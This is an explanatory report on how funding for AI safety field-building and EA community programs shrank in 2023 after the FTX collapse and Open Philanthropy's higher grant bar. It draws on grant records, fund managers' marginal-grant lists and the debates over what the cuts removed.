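# Cuts to AI safety field-building and community programs in 2023

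## How people entered AI safety in 2022, and why the money shrank

AI safety is the field of technical research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing catastrophic harm. Field-building aims to increase the number and skill of people in a field through introductory courses, student groups, conferences and training programs.

In 2022 two large philanthropic funders supported much of the field-building in AI safety. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Future Fund, the FTX Foundation's program for grants on long-term risks, got its money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX's collapse in November 2022 ended the Future Fund, and Open Philanthropy became more selective about grants after a bad year for its investments. Many of the programs that brought newcomers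 into AI safety started 2023 with less money than they had a year earlier, and much less than they had planned on.

### The pipeline

People in the field use "pipeline" to mean the usual steps from first hearing about AI safety to doing paid work in it. Nobody had to take every step, but each one made the next easier.

Many newcomers started in a university student group. In August 2022, Asya Bergal and Claire Zabel, grantmakers at Open Philanthropy, said their team had just launched a fellowship that paid people to run such groups. The team had so far evaluated 78 organizers directly and offered money to 47. Open Philanthropy lists starting pay of $45,000 to $80,000 a year for a full-time organizer who is still an undergraduate in the US, and commonly another $2,000 to $40,000 a year for the group's expenses.

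Other people began with an online course. The standard one, AGI Safety Fundamentals, came out of a local group in Cambridge, England, whose course team became BlueDot Impact. According to BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact*, 450 people applied that year, 342 got an offer, and each student cost about £440. Open Philanthropy also backed BlueDot, which Alexander Berger (2023) lists among its 2022 grants in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*.

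Students then went to a conference or a retreat, where they could meet people who worked in AI safety professionally. The main conferences were the EA Globals, which the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs. CEA puts the cost in 2022 and 2023 at roughly $1,500 to $2,500 per attendee per event, and Open Philanthropy provided much of that money.

Training programs were the expensive step. The ML Alignment Theory Scholars program (MATS) pairs aspiring researchers with established ones in alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI, 2022) advertised a summer round with four weeks of part-time reading, a two-week trial project and eight weeks of research in Berkeley. Scholars got $6,000 for the opening stages and $16,000 at the end, plus housing and office space. SERI MATS named the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF),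 a pooled fund that makes small grants, as a financial backer of its winter round. The Future Fund paid for a different program, which *Introducing the ML Safety Scholars Program* described as nine paid weeks over the summer for undergraduates. Sixty-three students finished it, according to Woodside's *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective*, and the Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* puts its budget at about $330,000.

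The last step was a first grant or a job. The LTFF funded individuals, Open Philanthropy had its own early-career funding, and MATS offered to keep paying promising scholars after the summer. The Center for AI Safety estimated that it would cost $250,000 to support a PhD student for five years and $500,000 to support a talented research scientist for one.

Effective altruism (EA) organizations, which did not work on AI alone, ran several of these steps. EA is a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and its members also give to global health and farm animal welfare. EA had this role partly because people built up the route they had taken into the field. Bergal and Zabel observed that most people on longtermist projects, which aim to protect the far future, had got there through EA-style philosophical argument. Zabel doubted that anyone new to the case for AI risk would choose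 this as the best way to recruit. She found it "pretty niche", and thought most people would instead raise awareness of the particular risk among the relevant groups.

The funder also had some evidence that the route worked. In 2020, Eli Rose of Open Philanthropy surveyed about 200 people, most of them involved or interested in longtermist work, about what had led them there. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* lists the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, CEA and EA groups among the strongest influences. University groups received 65 to 75% of the credit that respondents gave to groups of any kind, and the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone received 40 to 55%. This is decent evidence that EA groups produced people whom Open Philanthropy valued, but much weaker evidence that they were the best way to do so. Rose invited mostly people whom the funder or its advisers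 already rated highly, heard little from anyone who had drifted away, and captured influences mainly from 2015 to 2018, when there were hardly any AI-specific student groups for comparison.

In March 2022, Claire Zabel's *Update from Open Philanthropy’s Longtermist EA Movement-Building team* listed outreach aimed specifically at AI safety among the projects she hoped to fund on a larger scale. Her team's grants, which Open Philanthropy later called capacity-building grants, served AI, pandemic preparedness and other long-term causes together. Cuts to EA conferences in 2023 therefore also reduced funding for AI safety, though nobody can say exactly by how much.

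### Two shocks

The FTX Future Fund launched in February 2022 and planned to give away between $100 million and $1 billion that year, according to The Block's *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior*. The whole team resigned on November 10, as FTX was collapsing (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). In their resignation letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and that the fund would probably fail to honor many grants it had already committed.

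That same week Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in its longtermist areas, including AI risk and the growth of the EA community. Holden Karnofsky, then its co-chief executive, explained that the organization would have to raise its funding bar, the minimum expected value per dollar a project needs to get a grant. Former FTX grantees would now be asking Open Philanthropy for money. Its own capital had also fallen, partly because Meta's share price had dropped. And the number of people with projects worth funding had been growing, which would have raised the bar even if FTX had survived.

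The pause ended around the turn of the year, and Open Philanthropy's *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”* (2023) describes how the new bar was set. Team leads ranked nearly all the longtermist grants of the previous 18 months, roughly by impact per dollar, and Karnofsky merged their rankings into one list with some FTX-funded grants added. He then calculated how much Open Philanthropy would spend if it funded everything above various points on the list, and compared those totals with a yearly budget that would use up the available capital over 20 to 50 years. About 40% of Open Philanthropy's own past longtermist grantmaking, measured in dollars, cleared the new bar outright. Another 30% or so would be funded only under certain conditions, such as the grant taking little time to investigate. Karnofsky offered 55% as a fair single estimate and called the exercise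 "very messy".

Karnofsky expected total longtermist funding to stay flat or rise, because so many good projects now lacked another funder, so the change did not amount to a 45% cut. In May 2023, Berger gave a similar account of Open Philanthropy as a whole. Its available assets had "lost almost half their value" over 2022, and it had dropped its goal of tripling its 2021 giving by 2025, but it still expected to recommend more in 2023 than in 2022. A funder's total can grow while many of its old grantees lose their grants, if there are enough new applicants. People who ran student groups or retreats therefore had to meet the higher bar whether or not total funding grew.

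Smaller funds also became more selective. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2023* (2023) report includes a June 2023 note on an earlier $200,000 grant to a prediction-market company. In it, a fund manager wrote that the same sum was now "arguably much more costly" than a year before, because it could now fund better projects elsewhere.

### Which year to measure from

Almost any comparison with 2022 makes 2023 look bleak, because 2022 was the peak of a boom. Zabel's team at Open Philanthropy committed about $26 million in 2020 and $60 million in 2021, and by March 2022 it had passed the previous year's figure. She wrote then that her team now prioritized saving capable people's time over saving money, because money was plentiful and such people were scarce. The policy was reasonable under those conditions, but it meant budgets grew faster than the number of newcomers they served.

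Conferences also grew and then faced tighter budgets. CEA held three EA Globals in 2022, with about 1,300 to 1,500 people at each, according to *EA Global in 2022 and plans for 2023*. The last time it held three in one year, in 2017, they drew about 1,200 people in total. People could also get travel money for any EA conference that accepted them. When CEA announced lower spending, it expected to restrict this funding.

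A fair assessment of a program's 2023 spending compares it with three baselines: what the program spent in 2021, what it spent in 2022, and what it had budgeted for 2023 before the collapse. A hypothetical program might have spent $200,000 in 2021 and $500,000 in 2022, planned to spend $800,000 in 2023, then lost funding and spent $400,000. That is twice its 2021 spending, 20% less than its 2022 spending, and half its planned budget.

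| Baseline | Amount | The $400,000 spent in 2023, by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in 2021 | $200,000 | 100% higher |
| Spending in 2022 | $500,000 | 20% lower |
| Budget for 2023, from before the collapse | $800,000 | 50% lower |

This program's budget in 2023 was half its 2022 level but twice its 2021 level, so whether it grew or shrank depends on which year it is compared with.

The best baseline for the 2023 cuts depends on the question. The planned budget is best for judging disruption, because people hire staff and book venues based on plans. But plans partly reflect hopes, and anyone making one in the autumn of 2022 did so while a new funder was talking about a billion dollars a year. Spending in 2022 is best for judging what participants noticed, such as a missing dinner or a refused travel grant. Spending in 2021 is best for showing the longer trend, though the comparison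 makes 2023 look somewhat better than it was, because more people wanted to enter the field by 2023 and the same money had to support more of them.

### Two questions and four answers

The dispute over 2023 is about what shrank or closed, and whether fewer people entered AI safety as a result. These questions need separate answers, because a conference can lose a third of its budget without reducing the number of future researchers, while closing a small course can mean a dozen fewer.

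The effect of a program, or of a cut, on the number of entrants depends on how many people would have entered without it. BlueDot Impact tried to estimate this for its 2022 course. Of the 342 people with places, 18 were working on AI safety when they joined, and 123 were doing so more or less full-time when BlueDot checked again in 2024. Of the 105 additional people, 85 had said when they applied that they wanted to enter the field, and BlueDot claims only to have sped them up or made them more effective. It believes that most of the other 20 would not be in AI safety without the course. At £440 a head, the course cost about £150,000, or some £7,500 for each of those 20, which is cheap if the estimate is even roughly right. However, BlueDot was judging its own work, based on career plans, online profiles and a survey of its alumni.

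One view is that the cuts reduced the number of people entering AI safety. Its supporters can point to cases like the AI Safety Field Building Hub, which used Future Fund money for outreach to AI researchers. The Hub closed after about six months as that money ran out, although it had a list of further projects. Later programs also depended on earlier ones. MATS looked for applicants who already knew what the online course taught, so a gap in early training could lead to a shortage of researchers some years later.

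Others hold that the cuts mostly removed spending of little value. Zabel thought, well before the collapse, that the best tenth of her team's grantmaking did at least ten times as much good per dollar as the worst tenth. The Center for AI Safety estimated how many quality-adjusted years of research various programs would add per million dollars, and got 340 for undergraduate research stipends, 140 for a student group at a top university and 4.7 for the Atlas Fellowship, a ten-day program for high-school students with a $9 million budget. If funders cut the programs at the bottom of such a list, they could save a lot of money and lose very little. But the estimates are rough. Many inputs were quick guesses, the Center didn't discuss its assumptions with Atlas's key organizers, and it counted research as 20% less valuable for each year of delay, which lowers the estimate for any program for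 teenagers. It's also not obvious that funders can tell which spending is least valuable. When CEA proposed to save on conference catering, for example, one commenter calculated that a dinner bought an extra hour of useful conversation for less money than the conference itself did.

A third view is that money moved from general EA community-building to programs specifically about AI. Bergal and Zabel were already inviting applications from AI safety student groups in August 2022, three months before FTX fell, so some of this shift would probably have happened without the crash. The shift also continued for years. According to Kairos' *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (2025), Open Philanthropy handed its funding for organizers of AI safety groups to Kairos, a smaller organization that combined the money with mentorship. To the extent that this view is right, falling budgets at EA organizations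 overstate how much funding AI safety lost.

Finally, the main limit may have been people rather than money. SERI named mentors' time as the constraint on MATS, and would sooner turn away a strong applicant than admit a weak one. BlueDot couldn't find enough discussion leaders in 2022 and called this a significant barrier to growth. Zabel worried about a shortage of grantmakers. But all of them were describing a year in which money was easy to get, and a program short of mentors then could still run short of cash once funding fell.

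## What grant records show about the size of the cut

The large funders publish lists of their grants, so in principle anyone can add up what field-building received before and after the crash. The fullest attempt is Joel Tan's *EA Meta Funding Landscape Report* (2024). Tan works at the Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH), an EA organization that compares causes and advises donors. A circle of donors commissioned the report to learn which kinds of "meta" work had too much money and which had too little.

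Meta funding pays for work that does good indirectly, by bringing in more people and money or by directing them better. CEARCH sorted it into four groups: prioritization (research into which causes and charities do the most good), effective giving (persuading people to donate to them), talent (getting people into high-impact careers), and a large miscellaneous group for everything else, including community-building, events, shared offices, student outreach and book purchases.

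By this count, meta funding was $109 million in 2021, $193 million in 2022 and $117 million in 2023. It rose 77% in 2022, then fell 39% in 2023, to 7% above its 2021 level.

Open Philanthropy supplied $299 million of the three-year total of $419 million, or 71%, so these swings mostly reflect one funder's choices. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* reports that its annual giving had nearly doubled in two years, to more than $750 million. But CEARCH found that Open Philanthropy's capacity-building grants tripled from 2021 to 2022, then fell by a third, to twice their 2021 level.

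If capacity-building grants doubled between 2021 and 2023 while total meta funding grew by only $8 million, other meta funding must have fallen. A separate tally, which tracks grants for building the EA movement back to 2012, puts capacity-building grants at about $34 million in 2021. Doubling would have added another $34 million, so other meta funding must have fallen by about $26 million. The 7% rise in the total therefore makes funding for AI safety's pipeline look worse than it was, because the pipeline depended heavily on capacity-building grants.

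The ratios are rough, though, and the 2021 baseline is uncertain. Zabel put her team's commitments that year at $60 million. Tripling that would give $180 million, leaving only $13 million of the 2022 total for every other funder and program, so CEARCH must have used a smaller 2021 figure. In the separate tally, the team's grants also less than doubled in 2022.

Meta funding also covers far more than AI safety. About $274 million of the $419 million went to longtermist work of all kinds, and CEARCH's published summary doesn't give a separate figure for AI. Another $51 million went to prioritization in global health. Some of the prioritization money never reached an outside program, because CEARCH counted what grantmakers spent on their own research.

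### The missing FTX money

CEARCH left FTX out of its totals because the bankruptcy estate was still reclaiming money from grantees, so CEARCH reasoned that the grants had worked more like loans. That makes sense for measuring what charities got to keep, but less sense for measuring how much changed between 2022 and 2023, because Future Fund money had paid for real programs, including the ML Safety Scholars summer program.

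The tally that goes back to 2012 does include FTX. It shows about $2 million for movement-building in 2015, $20 million in 2020, $51 million in 2021 and $141 million in 2022, including $43 million from the Future Fund. Adding that $43 million to CEARCH's 2022 figure raises the peak to $236 million and the fall in 2023 from 39% to 50%. In June 2023, the tally's compiler guessed that the year's total would be between half and two-thirds of 2022's, a fall of 33% to 50%, so the two counts roughly agree.

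Neither figure is precise. The tally counts only part of the budget of organizations that did movement-building on the side, and the share it counts is a judgment call. Its grand total rose from $245 million to about $290 million within weeks, after private donors shared their records and the compiler added some organizations. Some grantees kept their FTX money in reserve in case they had to return it, so spending from the FTX grants was less than $43 million.

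### Award dates and spending dates

Funders date a grant by when they award it, but the recipient may spend the money over several years. Good Ventures' *Global Priorities Institute*, a record from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, shows an award of about $2.3 million in August 2022 for two years of work. Longterm Wiki's *Early-Career Funding for Improving the Long-Term Future*, a copy of an Open Philanthropy record, shows about $4.8 million in scholarships awarded in February 2022, also for two years. Adding up awards by year counts all of this money in 2022 and none in 2023, although the scholarships were still supporting students that year.

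The largest such case may be CEA. Open Philanthropy lists $7.5 million of general support for it in 2021 and $26 million in 2022, but the list doesn't give the period the $26 million covered. If it covered two years and CEA spent half in each, $13 million would move from 2022 to 2023. The totals would become $180 million and $130 million, and the fall would shrink from 39% to 28%.

That correction treats one grant differently from all the others. A consistent alternative is to assume that every recipient spent half its grant in the year of the award and half in the year after. Spending would then be $151 million in 2022 (half of the 2021 awards plus half of the 2022 awards) and $155 million in 2023.

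| How the money is counted | 2022 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEARCH's totals, by award date | $193M | $117M | −39% |
| With the Future Fund's $43M added | $236M | $117M | −50% |
| With CEA's $26M spread over two years | $180M | $130M | −28% |
| With every grant spread over two years | $151M | $155M | +3% |

The last row shows no fall in 2023, though one would follow in 2024 unless new awards recovered. This is an extreme case, since Open Philanthropy renewed some grants every year. Still, awards can drop steeply while organizations' spending drops much less. Only organizations that already held a long grant had this protection. Someone who applied for a first retreat grant in March 2023 faced the higher funding bar immediately.

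The lists also have gaps. Open Philanthropy's page shows two general-support grants to CEA in 2023, $4.7 million in January and $11 million in June, for a total 40% below the $26 million of 2022. But Longterm Wiki's *Centre for Effective Altruism* lists another grant of $3.4 million from November 2023. Including it reduces the fall to 27%, and the grant's notes mention a further grant to CEA at the same time, so the true fall was smaller still. Open Philanthropy revised the amount of the November grant as late as August 2025, so totals compiled in 2023 or 2024 may not match the database today.

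### Estimates for AI safety alone

In mid-2023, Stephen McAleese projected in *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* that the major EA funders would give AI safety about 30% less that year than in 2022. He expected about $50 million from Open Philanthropy, down from $73 million.

When McAleese updated his post using later grant records, he put Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants for 2023 at about $46 million, below his own projection. Other observers had reasonably thought the projection too low, because they had counted about $36 million in public AI grants from January to July, which pointed to roughly $60 million for the full year.

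The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money mainly from the investor Jaan Tallinn. McAleese estimated its AI safety grants at about $7 million for 2022 and about $30 million for 2023.

| AI safety grants, by McAleese's counts | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $73M | $46M | $63.6M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $7M | $30M | $13.2M |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $5M | $4.3M | $4M |
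| Future Fund | $32M | none | none |
| Total | $117M | $80.3M | $80.8M |
| Total without the Future Fund | $85M | $80.3M | $80.8M |

Total funding fell 31% in 2023, almost exactly as McAleese had projected, but only 6% if the Future Fund is excluded. The end of the Future Fund therefore accounts for nearly all of the net decline in these figures, and Tallinn's money made up for most of Open Philanthropy's drop. The $32 million figure for the Future Fund may be too high, because FTX may not have paid some of those grants. The 2022 figures also come from the first version of the post and the later ones from its updates, so differences of a few million dollars mean little.

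However, McAleese mostly counted money for research. His examples of what Tallinn's fund supported in 2023 are organizations such as Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center's evaluations team, and their funding did not replace the grants that student groups lost.

We can learn just as little about recruitment from the fall in Open Philanthropy's AI grants. In 2022 it made three unusually large AI awards: $14.5 million for alignment projects on deep learning, $13.3 million for research at MIT on trends in AI, and $10.7 million for Redwood Research. Together they come to $38 million, which is more than half of that year's $73 million and more than the $27 million decline. Open Philanthropy could have funded every AI safety course and fellowship at its 2022 level and its total would still have fallen sharply.

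### Whether AI-specific field-building fell too

Open Philanthropy's grant categories don't allow a direct comparison of 2022 and 2023 grants for general EA programs and AI-specific ones, because none of the categories is specifically for AI safety field-building. That comparison would be the best test of whether money simply moved from the general programs to the AI-specific ones.

Open Philanthropy's database lists field-building grants under at least two categories. The AI risk category, which also contains research grants, includes $1.67 million for the summer 2023 round of MATS and a grant for an AI safety office at Harvard. The capacity building category includes $388,890 for BlueDot Impact and grants for machine-learning and AI safety bootcamps. One technology-policy fellowship, at $2.87 million, appears under both AI and biosecurity, so a careless count could include it twice.

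Capacity building also includes plenty of spending only loosely connected to AI, such as $1.7 million for videos by the YouTube channel Kurzgesagt, $1.77 million for translations related to effective altruism, and $8.9 million for a coworking space in Harvard Square. The general programs are harder to classify. In October 2023, Open Philanthropy gave $4.25 million to 80,000 Hours, which ranked AI as its top problem but also advised people on others. Whether the AI-specific total rose or fell could depend on how much of that grant is counted as AI safety funding.

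Tracking individual recipients avoids the sorting problem, and the few that can be tracked don't show a clear fall in funding. A summer research fellowship on existential risk at the University of Chicago received $207,000 in June 2022 and $285,000 in May 2023, a 38% increase. Longterm Wiki's *BlueDot Impact* lists support for BlueDot in June of both years but gives no amount for 2022.

Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety $5.2 million in November 2022 and about $5.9 million over two grants in 2023. Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety* records the second 2023 grant, for $1.9 million, as an "exit grant". It gave the Center about a year of operating money as Open Philanthropy withdrew, and it raised the 2023 total above the 2022 grant.

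These three recipients are a small and biased sample, because all of them got money in 2023. The database has no record of programs that Open Philanthropy turned down that year, or of programs that never applied because their founders had heard that money was short.

Good Ventures offers its whole database as a download, with the topic, award date and amount of each grant, so a researcher could get a better count by labeling the field-building grants by hand. In 2026 the funding platform Manifund released a compilation that covers many more funders, but warned that AI had assigned most of the cause labels and that they might be wrong.

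Comparisons over a longer period weakly suggest that general programs lost more. In a discussion of *Historical EA funding data* (2025), an updated count of grants by several EA funders, one reader calculated that meta funding was 21% lower in 2024 than in 2022, while longtermist funding was 13% lower. But the longtermist category consists largely of research, so it can't be used to measure funding for AI safety courses and fellowships. The public records indicate a large fall in awards for EA meta work as a whole, but they don't establish whether awards for AI-specific field-building fell, stayed level or rose.

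### Doubts about what the money bought

A smaller budget only matters to AI safety if the money was useful, and CEARCH wasn't convinced that all of it was. It concluded that community-building "may be a less valuable intervention" unless organizations could explain more clearly how their work leads to results and let outsiders check their cost-effectiveness. It wanted evidence of impact and not just of engagement, since people can be enthusiastic at an event without changing their careers.

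A community organizer replied that he had seen the work bring people into useful jobs. A staff member of 80,000 Hours pointed to its 2022 user survey, in which 1,021 of 2,138 respondents thought 80,000 Hours had increased their impact and 26 thought it had reduced it. On a stricter measure, 266 respondents (12%) thought there was more than a 30% chance that 80,000 Hours had caused them to take a new job or course.

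A former large donor to 80,000 Hours agreed that it had enormous influence, but argued that influence is not the same as impact. Someone might leave good work in another field for an AI job that suits them less well, and still sincerely report that the advice had helped. The survey is decent evidence that the programs changed careers, which is what matters for counting entrants to AI safety, but it can't show that the changes were good. People who liked the advice were also probably more likely to answer.

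Tan also asked whether an EA organization would rather have $5,000 a year from a young professional or ten more job applications. From his conversations, he thought that small organizations would take the money and that larger ones had no strong preference. The organizer objected that people can try for a job first and donate later if they fail. Tan accepted this, but worried that people who focus on getting a job in the movement often never start donating.

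CEARCH's study drew more criticism for its interviews than for its calculations. An employee of EA Funds, which runs the Long-Term Future Fund, disputed many of the views the study attributed to its leaders, and a manager at CEA complained that he hadn't known his remarks would become public, but neither challenged the yearly totals.

Tan and the EA Funds employee also disagreed about why community-builders were struggling to raise money. Tan agreed that funders' standards had risen, but thought the main reason was that less money was available. The EA Funds employee called 2022 an era of "unjustly excessive spending".

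## What grantmakers said they stopped funding

In 2023, the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) described in unusual detail the applications that just missed funding, which grant records don't show. The fund is a good place to look for newcomers who missed out on funding because anyone could apply at any time, and some applicants wanted only a few months' pay to retrain. Between March 2022 and March 2023, it received 878 applications and made 263 grants worth about $9.1 million, or $34,600 each on average, according to the fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023).

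### How a higher bar turns people away

One manager at the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) takes charge of each application and scores it from −5 to +5, where zero means the grant would do no more good than burning the money. Other managers may add scores, and the fund approves the grant if the average is above a threshold. The threshold was 2.0 before November 2022, 2.5 from then until July 2023, and 2.9 by August. The managers raised it the first time because longtermist projects as a whole had less money, and the second time because the LTFF itself was running short.

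If one manager gave an application a 4 and another gave it a 1, the average of 2.5 would have passed comfortably in October 2022 but failed in August 2023.

The Long-Term Future Fund calculated that its first new bar would have excluded 28% of the grants it made earlier in 2022, assuming that managers scored consistently over time. On July 3, 2023, the fund was low on cash, with $992,870.53 in reserve, about one month's spending at that spring's rate, and it put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that had cleared the new bar. If both figures applied to the same 100 grants from early 2022, the fund would reject 28, delay 29 and pay 43 promptly. This estimate is rough because the 40% came from a later set of applications and the fund expected to pay several of the delayed grants eventually.

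Applications to the LTFF were also rising, from an average of 35 a month in late 2021 to 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023. Its acceptance rate would therefore have fallen even if it had kept making the same number of grants, so the number of grants is the better measure of lost places. The fund paid 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, about 20 a month. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) reports 141 grants over the next 11 months, about 13 a month. The monthly number of grants fell by 37%, while the acceptance rate fell by almost half, from 37.4% to 19.3%. Many of these grants went to established researchers, so neither figure shows how many newcomers lost out.

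### Where newcomers stood

In August 2023, the LTFF's managers published a list of fictional grants, grouped by funding level, to show donors what their money would buy. Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, ranked six months of applications by average score and added up their costs, starting with the highest-scoring. He and Linch Zhang, another fund manager, drew applications at random from each part of the ranking, and Zhang combined them into fictional ones to protect the applicants. Each higher funding level adds projects the fund couldn't afford at the level below.

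Two months later, *What do Marginal Grants at EAIF Look Like?* (Linch Zhang, 2023) did the same for the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF), a sister fund that pays for EA groups, student programs and other community projects.

| Money for six months | The LTFF would add, for example | The EAIF would add, for example |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | A year's pay for a highly recommended computer science PhD graduate ($55,000) | A biology PhD student's place on a think-tank program ($6,000) |
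| $1 million | Four months' pay for a physics PhD student moving into AI safety ($7,500) | Nine months' pay for the organizer of a professionals' group ($45,000); a program introducing college freshmen to EA ($35,000) |
| $5 million | Nine months' pay for a recent master's graduate working with a senior safety researcher ($75,000) | Summer housing for 15 student interns ($40,000); six months of a shared workspace ($15,000) |
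| $7.5 million | A year's pay for a PhD graduate whose earlier retraining grant had produced little ($85,000) | No examples at this level |
| $10 million | Six months' pay for a junior software engineer doing alignment research ($40,000); a philosophy master's degree ($12,000) | Social media content for a new national group ($10,000) |

The LTFF's old bar of 2.0 corresponds to the $7.5 million level, and the bar of 2.5 corresponds to the $5 million level. The August bar of 2.9 fell between the $1 million and $5 million levels.

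The higher bar excluded people with thinner records rather than a whole category of grant, since people changing careers or early in them appear at almost every level. Zhang described a common kind of applicant who is finishing or just out of a degree at an elite university and wants to spend 6 to 12 months on a mentor's research idea, or to take an AI safety course and read. This person has been to a reading group or an EA conference and seems more competent than most, but shows "nothing exceptional". Zhang thought a typical application of this kind would fall a bit below 2.5 and just above 2.0.

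The fund would probably have paid this person in October 2022 and turned them down in December. This is unusually direct evidence linking the funding bar to the number of newcomers, although it rests on one manager's judgment.

Students could still get money when the funding bar was near its highest. The LTFF gave Gabriel Mukobi $40,680 for nine months of tuition at Stanford, starting in September 2023. He had founded the AI alignment group there and had perfect grades. Some managers doubted his research plans, but they approved the grant after judging him better at directing his own work than the weakest MATS graduates they would fund.

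Community spending shows a similar pattern. A project management workshop for staff of longtermist organizations was at the LTFF's $7.5 million level, so it would have lost funding as soon as the bar rose in November 2022. The EAIF had about $1.5 million in October 2023, enough for the group organizer and the freshman program but for only a few of the projects at the next level, such as the workspace and the interns' housing. This supports the view that cuts first removed the spending grantmakers judged less valuable. But the two lists contain only about 35 examples, the managers scored applications carefully only near the threshold, and Zhang warned that he knew the EAIF less well.

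By November the LTFF had a better idea of how high its funding bar would be. In *Hypothetical grants that the Long-Term Future Fund narrowly rejected* (2023), Parikh listed fictional versions of the best applications the fund had recently turned down. One was from a software engineer with seven years' experience who wanted $50,000 for six months of retraining. Another was from a graduate with less than three years' work experience who wanted $40,000 to look for a way into AI policy in Washington. A third applicant had just finished a master's degree in AI and needed $7,000 to prepare a paper before starting a PhD.

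Parikh was asking for donations, which gave him a reason to make the rejected projects look good. But he told readers to give less if the list didn't impress them. The fund sometimes offered applicants a smaller grant instead of rejecting them, though Parikh said many had better-paid alternatives and found even a 20% cut unattractive.

According to Zhang and colleagues, the fund's bar for grants peaked around September 2023 and was back to roughly its early-2023 level by spring 2024. They expected the fund to accept borderline applications like those on Parikh's list from then on, although the bar was still higher than in 2022.

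### The shortage of summer 2023

Open Philanthropy supplied 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022 and 84% of the EA Infrastructure Fund's. In August 2023, Caleb Parikh announced that Open Philanthropy would stop giving the two funds fixed grants. For six months, it would instead give $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million per fund.

Saving money was only part of the reason for the change. Parikh and Open Philanthropy also wanted a second funder that could make its own decisions, so that small projects would rely less on Open Philanthropy and feel freer to disagree with it. Claire Zabel wrote that the match was meant to amplify the judgment of other donors and shouldn't be read as a strong endorsement of the funds. However, the match tied the funds' income to public donations just as those were falling. Parikh blamed the fall partly on a poor year for technology shares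 and cryptocurrency.

| Per month | LTFF | EAIF |
|---|---|---|
| Spending target | $1 million | $800,000 |
| Expected income in August, with the match | $360,000 | $200,000 |
| Gap in August | $640,000 | $600,000 |
| Available to spend after September's donations | $550,000 | $250,000 |
| Gap in September | $450,000 | $550,000 |

The size of the gap depends on the target. The LTFF had spent about $1 million a month in the spring of 2023, but its average since January 2022 was closer to $760,000. Using that average as the target reduces the September gap from $450,000 to about $210,000. The EAIF's target was even less firm. Its managers based it on the share of past spending that they thought would meet Open Philanthropy's bar, with only brief input from Open Philanthropy.

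Oliver Habryka, an LTFF manager, said that many MATS participants had applied for funding to continue research they had begun in the program, and that their applications were urgent and better than usual. One prospective donor suggested funding people for a few months at a time until richer donors arrived in December. Zhang replied that people on three-month grants would spend much of their time looking for jobs, and that some would leave for companies or universities.

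On September 13, Linch Zhang (2023) reported that donations had come in and that neither the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) nor the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF) was still "very funding constrained" for the next six months, though both could use more. By December 21, the LTFF had claimed all of its matching funds. The EAIF had claimed only $1.3 million of its $3.5 million, and Zhang didn't expect it to get the rest. Donors apparently preferred a fund that mostly supported AI safety to one for EA community-building, which fits a shift of money from general programs to AI-specific ones.

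The EAIF's later accounts make it doubtful that a lack of money limited its grantmaking. Tom Barnes (2024), one of its grantmakers, reports that it made 347 grants worth $13.4 million over 2022 and the first half of 2023, or about $740,000 a month. *Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) reports that the fund paid 41 grants worth $1.39 million from mid-June 2023 to March 2024, or about $146,000 a month, a fall of 80%. Yet over roughly the same months the fund received $3.2 million, and it ended them with $2.3 million in reserve.

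The EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF) paid out less than half its income, so it must have turned some applicants away for reasons other than lack of cash. Its chair had left, Parikh was filling in, and the managers were rethinking what the fund was for. In November 2024 the fund said that money was no longer a constraint, but that its bar was still higher than in earlier years and it would refuse some projects it had once supported (EA Infrastructure Fund, *EAIF isn’t currently funding constrained*, 2024). So at least some of the cut to community projects reflected a change of mind about their value.

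### Whether training should lose its funding first

The alignment researcher John Wentworth, himself an LTFF grantee, argued in July 2023 that training and recruitment grants had lost more of their value than other grants. In earlier years, he wrote in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, grantmakers could fund everyone they found promising and still have money left, and the hard part was turning that money into new researchers. By then there were more promising people than grants, so paying to train juniors or recruit more of them would "make a lot less sense".

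Suppose a funder can support ten researchers but knows of only six good ones. Training four more people adds four researchers to the field. If the funder already knows of 15 good ones, training four more leaves 19 people competing for ten grants and adds nobody to the field, unless a trainee is better than someone who already has a grant.

The argument is sound for that funder in that year, but it depends on the shortage lasting. Someone who starts an introductory course in 2023 may not need a research grant until 2025, and Wentworth said he didn't know whether the shortage was temporary. The argument also leaves out research jobs at companies, universities and governments. A larger pool of trainees could improve the best ten even if the number stayed at ten.

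Wentworth wasn't a grantmaker and was passing on what he had heard in conversation. The LTFF's ladder only partly supports his account. As he would predict, unexceptional students fell below the bar when it rose. But the physics student's $7,500 stipend stayed near the top, presumably because it was cheap, and fund managers counted the MATS participants among their best opportunities. The LTFF seems to have judged junior applicants individually.

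### Money or grantmakers

One commenter replied to Wentworth that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, lacked staff, not money. When the commenter asked its employees at a conference, they said they didn't have enough qualified AI safety grantmakers to give money away fast enough. Another commenter objected that Open Philanthropy had publicly raised its bar for grants, which funders do when money is the limit.

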